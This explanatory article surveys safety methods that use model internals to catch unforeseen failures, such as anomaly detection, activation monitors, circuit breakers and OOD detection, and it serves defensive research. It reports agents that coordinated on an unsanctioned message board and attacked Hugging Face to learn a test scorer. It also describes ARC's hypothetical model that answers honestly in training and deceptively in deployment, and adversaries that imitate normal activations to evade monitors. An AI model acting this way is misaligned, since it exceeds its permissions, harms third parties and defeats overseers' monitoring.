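# Safety methods that use model internals to catch failures nobody specified in advance

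## What a safety method has to be told in advance

A threat-agnostic safety method catches or prevents failures of an AI system, and its developers build it without examples or a description of the particular attack or failure it should stop. For most safeguards, developers collect known attacks or known bad outputs, then train the model to refuse them or a filter to block them. Threat-agnostic methods mostly work on the model's internals, which are the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an output. The theory is that a failure can affect these numbers detectably even if nobody anticipated it. The main proposals are mechanistic anomaly detection, one-class monitors, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. Probes, small classifiers that read a chosen property from the internals, belong to the same literature, although they need more information beforehand.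 Every method in this group requires its developers to know something in advance, and the methods differ largely in what that is.

### Activations, attacks and scores

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result on. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million activations. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but a customer who uses it only through a company's website cannot.

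Much of the research concerns deliberate attacks, though some failures involve no attacker. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a rare word or a certain style of writing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions inside material that the model is processing for a user, such as an email. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) point out in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* that in all these cases the operator cannot tell from the input alone whether the model will misbehave, and tests on clean data miss the problem. Attacks that work by the same method form an attack family, such as role-play prompts or meaningless-looking suffixes optimised by a computer search.

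The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful behaviour, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. A detector's operator can always lower the attack success rate by accepting more false positives, so a comparison has to hold one of the two rates fixed. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which compares ways of detecting backdoors in text classifiers, sets every detector to the same nominal false positive rate of 5%. Even 5% is high in practice, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would stop 50,000 of them.

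AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss an entire family of attacks. Suppose one family makes up 5% of attacks and always scores below every harmless input, while all other attacks score above every harmless input. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch that family would also flag every harmless input.

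### Four things a builder may need

Authors use several labels for the idea. Min and colleagues call their monitor threat-agnostic. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call theirs attack-agnostic, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write of failures that developers have not identified. The labels cover different amounts of prior knowledge, and it is clearer to separate what a builder may need to have in hand:

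- the trigger, that is, the exact feature of the input that sets the failure off;
- the attack family, from a description or from samples;
- the harmful outcome, that is, what the bad output or action looks like, however it came about;
- examples of normal behaviour, often called a trusted set, on which the builder assumes that the model works as it should.

A method is threat-agnostic in the strict sense if its builder needs only examples of normal behaviour. In a weaker sense, the term also covers a method whose builder must know the harmful outcome but not the trigger or the attack family.

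| Method | Trigger | Attack family | Harmful outcome | Normal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | no | no | no | yes |
| One-class monitor | no | no | no | yes |
| Probe | no | not by name, but training examples may come from known attacks | yes, as labelled examples | yes, for contrast |
| Latent adversarial training (untargeted) | no | no | no | yes, ordinary tasks with correct answers |
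| Circuit breakers | no | not in training, though known attacks guided the settings | yes, as sample outputs | yes |

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags outputs that a model produces for a different internal reason than usual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), the defender receives a trained model and a trusted set, but knows nothing about how the model was made or what anomalies may appear. For each new input, the defender has to decide whether the output comes from the same mechanisms that produce outputs on the trusted set. A one-class monitor is a simpler detector that flags anything far from normal examples. Min and colleagues fit theirs to 200 clean examples and set the alarm threshold so that about a tenth of clean inputs should exceed it.

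Both depend heavily on the choice of those examples. Min and colleagues assume that their examples come from the inputs the operator expects in deployment. If an operator calibrates on English customer questions and then receives Portuguese contracts, the monitor may well flag the contracts. So even needing only normal examples is a substantial requirement, and it may be hard to meet for a general-purpose assistant.

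Probes are among the methods that need the most specified in advance, because somebody has to name the property to detect and find examples of it. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, train monitors on cases labelled for the behaviour in question, such as whether a user's hint changed the model's answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends such monitors as one layer of defence and adds that they need calibration and validation. A probe can still be fairly general if the labelled property is general, as deception is.

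Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well while an optimiser perturbs its activations in the worst way it can find. Casper and colleagues needed only ordinary labelled task data, because their optimiser is set up to make the model's answers as wrong as possible. They left a targeted variant for later work. In that variant, the builder has to supply a specific bad output for the optimiser to aim at.

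Circuit breakers alter the activations behind harmful output so that the output breaks down. Zou and colleagues write that they do not need to identify every input that could lead to harmful output, but they do need "coverage of a well defined set of such outputs". They also need a retain set of harmless material on which the model's behavior should not change.

Prior knowledge can also enter through tuning. Zou and colleagues used attack cases from the validation part of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, to choose their training settings. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing ordinary performance and robustness across layers. Neither step amounts to training on the attacks in the final test, but a builder facing a wholly unknown failure would have no examples of it to tune on.

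### How much a method has to understand

The methods also differ in how much they use of the model's internals. The original proposal for MAD is the most demanding. It came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment. ARC's informal 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model behaves as it does on the trusted set. A new case is anomalous if that explanation does not cover it. The essay says that nobody yet had an adequate notion of "explanation" for this purpose, and that finding explanations might be impossible even with such a notion.

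Later work requires less advance knowledge. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) aims to detect when an episode is abnormal without understanding every facet of the model's reasoning. Keenan and colleagues consider complete reverse-engineering of large models intractable, so they want only to detect that an unusual mechanism is active and then hand the case to people with interpretability tools. Their detector flags unusual mechanisms without identifying them. It slightly perturbs the weights many times and checks whether the model's errors on the new input rise and fall with its errors on trusted inputs.

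Other methods use learned features. A probe finds a pattern in the activations that correlates with a property such as "this statement is false". A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, finds many such patterns, which people can often interpret. These methods give a partial understanding of the model, since they show what it represents but usually not how it uses those representations.

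The methods that need the least advance information use plain statistics. Min and colleagues' monitor records how much the activations change from each layer to the next, then measures how far a new input's changes are from the average for clean examples, scaled by how much the clean examples vary. A deviation of 2 therefore raises the score much more in a direction where clean inputs vary by 0.1 than in one where they vary by 5. Nobody needs to know what any direction means. However, the score only measures how unusual an input is, so a rare but harmless request can score as high as an attack.

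### The argument in four premises

The case for methods of this kind rests on four claims, which their advocates seldom set out together:

1. Some serious failures will occur that nobody foresaw.
2. Many different inputs lead to harm through a small number of internal states.
3. Developers can characterise those states without examples of the failure.
4. The characterisation still holds for new attacks and new behaviours.

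The claim about unforeseen failures is the best supported. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which studies odd behaviours that models pick up from their training data, observes that providers typically discover the full range of failures only after release, once many different users have tried the system. The paper's tool for finding such behaviours earlier still starts from a written description of the failure.

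*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on *R*, the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure that has not yet appeared in testing. Under the paper's assumptions, *R* never rises as testing goes on and eventually approaches zero, and the bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test. But even if *R* is only 0.001 when testing stops, at least one new kind of failure is almost certain within the next 10,000 sessions. The guarantee assumes that test inputs resemble what users will send, or differ from it in a known way, which isn't true when an attacker searches for weak spots. It also assumes that someone can recognise a failure on seeing it, so it doesn't cover subtle failures.

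An episode from July 2026 shows what an unforeseen failure can look like. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, examined OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they left over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams had seen message-board activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

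How unforeseen this episode was depends on how it is described. Developers had known for years that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI counts such cheating among the causes, but hundreds of agents organising a joint attack on another company was new. The episode also doesn't prove that catching such failures requires looking inside the model, since OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

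The idea that many inputs pass through few internal states is more contested. Casper and colleagues argue that the space of inputs is far too large to search, but that a model's layers hold compressed, more abstract versions of the concepts it works with. Failures may therefore be easier to provoke by changing its internal states. Zou and colleagues treat the representation behind a harmful output as independent of the attack that elicited it. Some recent evidence supports these claims. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds patterns that separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in the activations of several model families. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. A defence built on jailbreaks from a single harm category worked nearly as well on four other categories, with average attack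 success rates within 1.8 percentage points of those of the original defence.

*TERM* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its maps of activations in Llama-3.1-8B show jailbreak families scattered over several regions, some of which overlap with harmless inputs. The maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which distorts distances, and the paper treats the maps as qualitative. The findings are compatible because a classifier trained on examples from every family can learn to separate several clusters from normal traffic. A builder without examples would not know where those clusters are. Min and colleagues also report preliminary signs that jailbreaks disturb mainly the early layers, prompt injections the middle ones and backdoors later ones.

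If the bad states are scattered, that is a bigger problem for circuit breakers than for one-class monitors. Circuit breakers work against a new attack only if the states behind it coincide with those behind the sample outputs. A one-class monitor can work with any number of bad regions, as long as none of them lies among the normal examples.

Without examples of the failure, a method has to characterise the bad states indirectly, and each way of doing this has a known weakness. MAD and one-class monitors define what is normal and treat everything else as suspicious. Keenan and colleagues warn that an adversary can produce harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns, which is a threat to every method that looks only at where the activations lie. LAT instead searches for damaging states, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of the states it reaches correspond to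 no real input. Under some settings, the training also made a planted backdoor worse.

It is also unclear how much the internals add. Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors that had access to the model's original run with monitors that saw the same model reread an altered copy of the transcript. Access to the original run gave a consistent advantage, but of at most 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. The gain was larger on inputs where paraphrasing alone changed the model's behaviour. For the behaviours they studied, most of what the monitor used could be recovered by having the model reread the conversation. This may not be true of failures that barely show in the text, which are the ones that make people want to use internals.

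The last premise combines two claims. The first is that a defence can hold against a new attack aimed at a familiar harm, which is what most experiments test. The second, that it can also hold against a new behaviour, is harder to meet. The image-and-text result above carries over from one category of harmful request to another, but every case in it is a jailbreak that overcomes a refusal, and the defence needed sample jailbreaks to begin with. The result is therefore far from showing that a defence would catch agents that set up their own message board.

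MAD researchers face a similar gap because they cannot readily obtain models that deceive of their own accord. Instead, they plant backdoors and hope, as Keenan and colleagues put it, that methods that catch these will also work on anomalies that arise naturally. In its essay, ARC called backdoors one of the cleanest problems to study, but also much more artificial than the distinctions that matter in the end. It suggested making the exercise harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. A defender who won reliably under that rule would provide much stronger evidence for the fourth premise than a detector whose designers knew the backdoors in advance.

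## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and its record in deep learning

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Deep learning researchers have worked on it for about a decade, making it the longest test so far of whether a network's internals can reveal inputs it was not built for. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed standard tests for the problem and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term. Hundreds of papers followed. Many of their detectors learn only from familiar data, so in principle they are threat-agnostic in the strict sense.

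In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They then mix CIFAR-10's test images with images from elsewhere, such as the photographs of house numbers in the SVHN dataset, and measure how well a score separates the two. Unfamiliar images may show a class the network never learned, which is called semantic shift, or a known class in a new form, such as a blurred dog, which is called covariate shift. Standard benchmarks count only semantic shift as out-of-distribution (OOD), because the classifier should still recognize a blurred dog as a dog.

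### Three scores

The simplest score comes from the network's last step. A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a maximum of 0.98, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. A detector flags any input whose maximum falls below a threshold.

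This works surprisingly well. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and did equally well at separating film reviews from reviews of other products. It did poorly when the new inputs resembled the training data. With a network trained to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, the AUROC for distinguishing blog posts from that text was only 0.61.

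The top probability is also a bad measure of confidence by itself. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC for distinguishing digits from noise was still 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved from the output to the activations. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average in units of the data's own spread. The basic version has three steps:

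1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations *f*(*x*) at some layer.
2. Compute the average *μ*_c for each class *c*, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how the activations spread around their class averages.
3. For a new input, compute (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c) for every class and keep the smallest value. If even that is large, the input is far from every class.

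Suppose, in two dimensions, that a class has its average at (0, 0) and that its activations have a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them. The distance of a point (*a*, *b*) is then √(*a*²/4 + *b*²/0.01). The point (2, 0) scores √(4/4) = 1, and the point (0, 0.5) scores √(0.25/0.01) = 5. In Euclidean distance, the first point is four times as far from the average as the second. But familiar data often stray by 2 in the first direction and almost never by 0.5 in the second, so (0, 0.5) is the more unusual point. Lee and colleagues leave out the square root, which changes the scores to 1 and 25 but keeps their order.

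The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that a classifier built from such clouds has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier. This makes the assumption plausible for a trained network but doesn't prove it.

The full method improves the score by combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each input to bring it closer to the nearest class. In practice, this alteration separates familiar from unfamiliar images more cleanly. One test used a CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The basic distance caught 54.5% of the house numbers, the full method caught 96.4%, and the maximum softmax probability caught 32.5%.

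But the full method needs more information. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the alteration using 1,000 validation images for each pair of datasets, including images from the same OOD dataset used in the test. Since a real operator may have no such images, they also tried tuning on familiar images and adversarially altered copies of them. The resulting drop in detection varied widely. One CIFAR-10 network caught 98.1% of the images in LSUN, a dataset of scenes, down from 98.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rate fell from 90.9% to 56.6% on LSUN and from 91.9% to 41.9% on house numbers.

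The third score needs neither class labels nor OOD examples. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and some kinds can compute the likelihood *p*(*x*) of any input, which is a density that should be high for data like the training set and low elsewhere. A normalising flow, for example, uses an invertible network *g* to turn an image into a point *z* = *g*(*x*) in a space with a simple known distribution. It then computes

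log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det ∂*g*/∂*x*|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around *x*. Flagging inputs of low likelihood looks like the most principled approach of all, and for some time many researchers expected it to be robust.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood it assigned to images of house numbers. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value in an image using the model, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.464 bits per value and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so a house number needed about 3,300 fewer bits than the kind of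 image the model was trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, which needed 1.833 bits per value against 2.958 for clothing.

Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem as Glow, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. The reverse did not happen when a model was trained on house numbers, as it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

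Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the spread of the data. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie near the centre of the region that CIFAR-10 covers. A one-dimensional case shows why this raises the likelihood. A model that perfectly fits data with mean 0 and variance 1 gives that data an average log density of −1.42. It gives data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, which it has never seen, an average of −1.04, because more of those points lie near the peak.

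For images, they approximate the gap in average log-likelihood between an unfamiliar set *q* and the training set *p* as

½ Tr[*H* (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

where *H* is the curvature of the model's log density and the Σs are the covariances of the two sets. The curvature is negative near a peak. If the unfamiliar set also varies less, the bracket is negative too and the gap comes out positive. The derivation assumes equal averages and, for this conclusion, a simplified flow that stretches space equally everywhere. Two further observations fit the explanation. Greying the images, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored highest of all at 0.589 bits.

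*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation. Deciding whether an input is more likely to come from some other source requires the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In the paper's example, familiar data have mean 0, unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring inputs by their likelihood under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A much less accurate model, with its mean pushed towards minus infinity, gives 0.92 because it flags large positive values but not large negative ones. But choosing that model requires knowing that the unfamiliar values tend to be higher.

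They also describe a model that learns how common each breed is in a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so every dog looks far more suspicious than any cat. A detector meant to catch other animals should ignore breeds. The right level of detail depends on what the user counts as unfamiliar, which the training data don't determine.

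Some fixes for generative models work, but they again require advance information. Nalisnick and colleagues mention one that exposes the model to outliers during training. Better image generators did not remove the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues found that a modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, did badly at detecting pictures of textures as unfamiliar, although it did decently on photographs of plants and animals.

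### Benchmarks and what they changed

Early papers each used their own choice of datasets, so their results were hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (2022) tested 35 methods on a common set of benchmarks and divided the unfamiliar images into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD images show new classes in a similar style, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 network, other small photographs of objects are near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. The enlarged version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), covers 40 methods and includes ImageNet.

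The table shows AUROCs from that comparison for five scores that don't require retraining the network. Two have already been described. Of the other three, relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all training data, nearest neighbours uses the distance to the closest training examples, and ASH prunes activations late in the network before computing its score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
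|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

None of the five scores is best on every dataset. ASH is the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, while nearest neighbours ranks first on near cases for CIFAR-10 but fourth for ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax score in every comparison in its original paper, but it is barely better than guessing on near cases for ImageNet. Performance also depends on the network, since ASH lost much of its advantage on transformers, which language models also use.

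Near cases are usually harder to detect than far ones, but part of the gap on ImageNet comes from how Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes made it hard to separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the softmax score did slightly better on near cases (0.80) than on far ones (0.78). An operator therefore cannot assume that a detector will catch every input that looks very different from the training data.

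Zhang and colleagues also criticise how earlier researchers tuned their methods. Several papers, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis score, had chosen settings on samples of the OOD test data. In the first *OpenOOD*, the outliers available for training shared classes with the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The newer version keeps the training, validation and test classes apart, but it still gives developers a milder form of advance knowledge by letting them tune on some OOD images. For ImageNet, these images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets.

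Detectors trained on outliers can do better when the test inputs resemble those outliers. The best known method, outlier exposure, teaches a network to be uncertain on a chosen set of outlier images. It had the highest near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, 0.88, but one of the near-OOD test sets resembled those images. On far-OOD inputs it scored 0.81, and several methods that used no outlier data scored higher.

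Zhang and colleagues' other test adds images of familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counts them as normal. On ImageNet, this lowered the near-OOD score of the maximum softmax probability from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other methods lost more than 10 percentage points. The detectors had partly been responding to style, so in use they would raise many false alarms whenever the camera or the users changed.

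### When a guarantee is possible

Theory gives one reason to expect such uneven results. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper on when OOD detection is learnable. Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best detector available in every permitted situation. They find a necessary condition for learnability and prove several impossibility theorems for cases that don't meet it.

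The condition requires the lowest achievable error on any mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to equal the weighted average of the lowest achievable errors on each kind alone. It can fail when the two kinds overlap. Suppose familiar inputs look like A half the time and like B half the time, while unfamiliar inputs always look like B. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the weighted average is zero. But on an even mixture, the best policy is to accept A and reject B, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If only a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, the best policy is to accept both A and B. A learner that sees only familiar data cannot tell which of these policies to use.

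A guarantee therefore requires restricting what the unfamiliar inputs can be, and the restriction must come from outside the training data. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for several existing methods.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data that suffices in every permitted situation, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the situation. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker standard, which brings theory closer to practice, where detection often works reasonably well. This is less reassuring for safety, because an operator cannot know when enough data has been collected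 if the amount needed depends on an unknown failure.

### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues go further than the benchmark critics, arguing that better scores and cleaner datasets cannot fix the usual approach because training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Distances between activations measure how unusual an input's activations are, and softmax scores measure uncertainty about which familiar class to choose, but neither establishes whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

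The paper's clearest example is a network that learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. Its activations for dogs fell almost entirely on top of those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had never needed the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so it hadn't learned them, and no formula applied afterwards could recover them.

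To measure how common this is, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar images in advance, so the classifier's remaining error estimates the minimum error of any method using those activations. They also tested how much the Mahalanobis distance would improve if it used only the directions most useful for a given OOD dataset. On networks trained on ImageNet, the gain averaged more than 10 percentage points of AUROC, but the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others. A detector for unknown failures therefore faces two problems: the activations may lack the relevant information, or they may contain it among many irrelevant directions, with nothing to indicate which directions matter.

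Softmax scores have different trouble. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Such images are perfectly familiar, yet the scores told them apart from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were confident about striped textures that belong to no class they knew. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image models on three OOD datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the maximum softmax probability let through 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. (The literature calls this share the false positive rate at 95%, but the errors it counts are missed anomalies and not false alarms.)

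One common remedy is to measure how uncertain the network is about its own parameters, for example by comparing several trained copies. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, so with unlimited familiar data it would disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". In one experiment, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

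### Replies and results since 2025

Li, Lu and colleagues concede that training on broad data helps. A network that has learned many distinctions is more likely to have learned the one needed to detect an unfamiliar input. The largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, missed between 45% and 56% of images from unfamiliar ImageNet-like classes, depending on the score, while a standard older network missed 77% to 82%. The larger model's error due to missing information was just over 5%. So most of the shortfall in large models comes from not knowing which directions to use, and better scores could reduce it even if their argument is right.

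Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) provides the best practical evidence that such room exists, although they did not write it as a reply. It examines why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others. One network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a hand-checked set of unfamiliar classes, while another with 84.5% accuracy missed 31.3%. In the networks that did badly, the activation vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes, than the assumption of identical Gaussian clouds allows, and short vectors received normal-looking scores whatever the image showed. This also explains why such detectors could miss an image of a single flat colour, which produces only weak activations.

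Their remedy is to first divide each activation vector by its length, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This makes the clouds more alike. For the 87.1% network, a measure of how much the classes differ in spread fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The change consistently improved detection across 44 models, and the best of them missed 18.4% of NINCO, a record at the time. The correction needs no OOD examples.

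This result weakens the claim that only a new kind of method can help, but the argument about missing information still stands. Rescaling cannot restore a feature that the network never learned, and a detector that misses 18.4% of anomalies while flagging 5% of normal inputs is at most a useful filter. The two papers also give conflicting evidence about why the distance works. Müller and Hein improved detection by making the Gaussian assumption more accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues deliberately replaced the covariance fitted to a standard ImageNet network's activations with a cruder one, and detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. A close fit to normal data sometimes helps, but it is evidently not what makes a detector good.

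*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites large medical and industrial benchmarks on which the performance of many methods still varies substantially outside the settings they were developed in. The paper proposes a single score drawn from several layers that requires no calibration on OOD data or tuning for each benchmark. The method is designed to avoid relying on advance knowledge, whereas such tuning was common in 2018.

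### From image classifiers to language models

The Mahalanobis formula works on a language model's activations without modification, and the one-class monitor of Min and colleagues uses a closely related formula. Broad training should also make the dogs-and-cats failure rarer, since representing many distinctions helps a model predict all kinds of text. Irrelevant directions remain a problem, since each layer has thousands of them.

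The maximum softmax probability transfers less well to language models. Their classes are the possible next tokens, and most sentences have many acceptable continuations. After "My favourite city is", a good model should spread its probability over dozens of names. Uncertainty about the answer is therefore an even weaker sign of an unfamiliar input than it is for photographs with several objects.

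Image methods are also hard to apply to language because text comes in sequences, according to *AP-OOD* (2026), which describes detection for text as underexplored. An image classifier usually gives a detector one vector per image. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 vectors per layer, so the detector's designer has to choose how to combine them. If the detector averages them, a single token that deviates by 10 units shifts the average by 0.01.

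It is also harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences from image captions as the OOD data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentences, the softmax-based scores let through 95% to 96% of the captions, which is no better than chance. But the captions posed the same task with the same three possible answers, so accepting them may have been correct. For a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet, very little text is clearly outside the training distribution, so in practice "unfamiliar" means unusual compared with an operator's trusted set.

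In the image benchmarks, novelty and failure also coincide, because a classifier must get any picture of a new class wrong. This avoids a difficulty that matters for safety, since a language model handles many novel requests correctly and can fail on a prompt made of ordinary sentences. The standard benchmarks don't include deliberate attacks either, although Zhang and colleagues warn that these can easily compromise existing OOD detectors.

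## An unusual reason as opposed to an unusual input

Unlike OOD detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for unusual reasons behind a model's outputs, whatever the input. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC developed the idea in 2022, and ARC's essay presenting it begins with the example of a diamond in a vault.

### The diamond in the vault

Several cameras watch the diamond, and a machine learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose security plans, accepting a plan only if the model predicts that the diamond will still appear on camera afterward. But the picture will look the same if a thief leaves a fake behind or feeds the cameras a false image. The model may well represent the difference internally, because predicting the picture requires modeling what happens in the vault. ARC calls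 the problem of extracting such information from a model "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

ARC's proposed solution starts from situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there. The next step is to explain, from the model's weights, why the model predicts such a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels show an unchanging diamond from several consistent angles. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

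If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer accounts for the prediction. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail this test. Atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

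Xu told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and tampering stands for anything that only makes them look that way. ARC hoped that the same method would catch a model that behaves well in training only because it has to. Its example is a video-prediction model whose real aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In deployment, it begins to give false answers, which vary with its strategy. The model uses the same parts of its network in both cases, but the mechanism differs. Operators who caught the change could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. ARC conceded that this would not be enough if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge the flagged case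 correctly.

### The formal question

The formal version uses a function *f* that combines the model with some property of its output, such as how clearly the predicted picture shows a diamond. On a training set *D*, *f*(*x*) varies around its mean E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new reasons.

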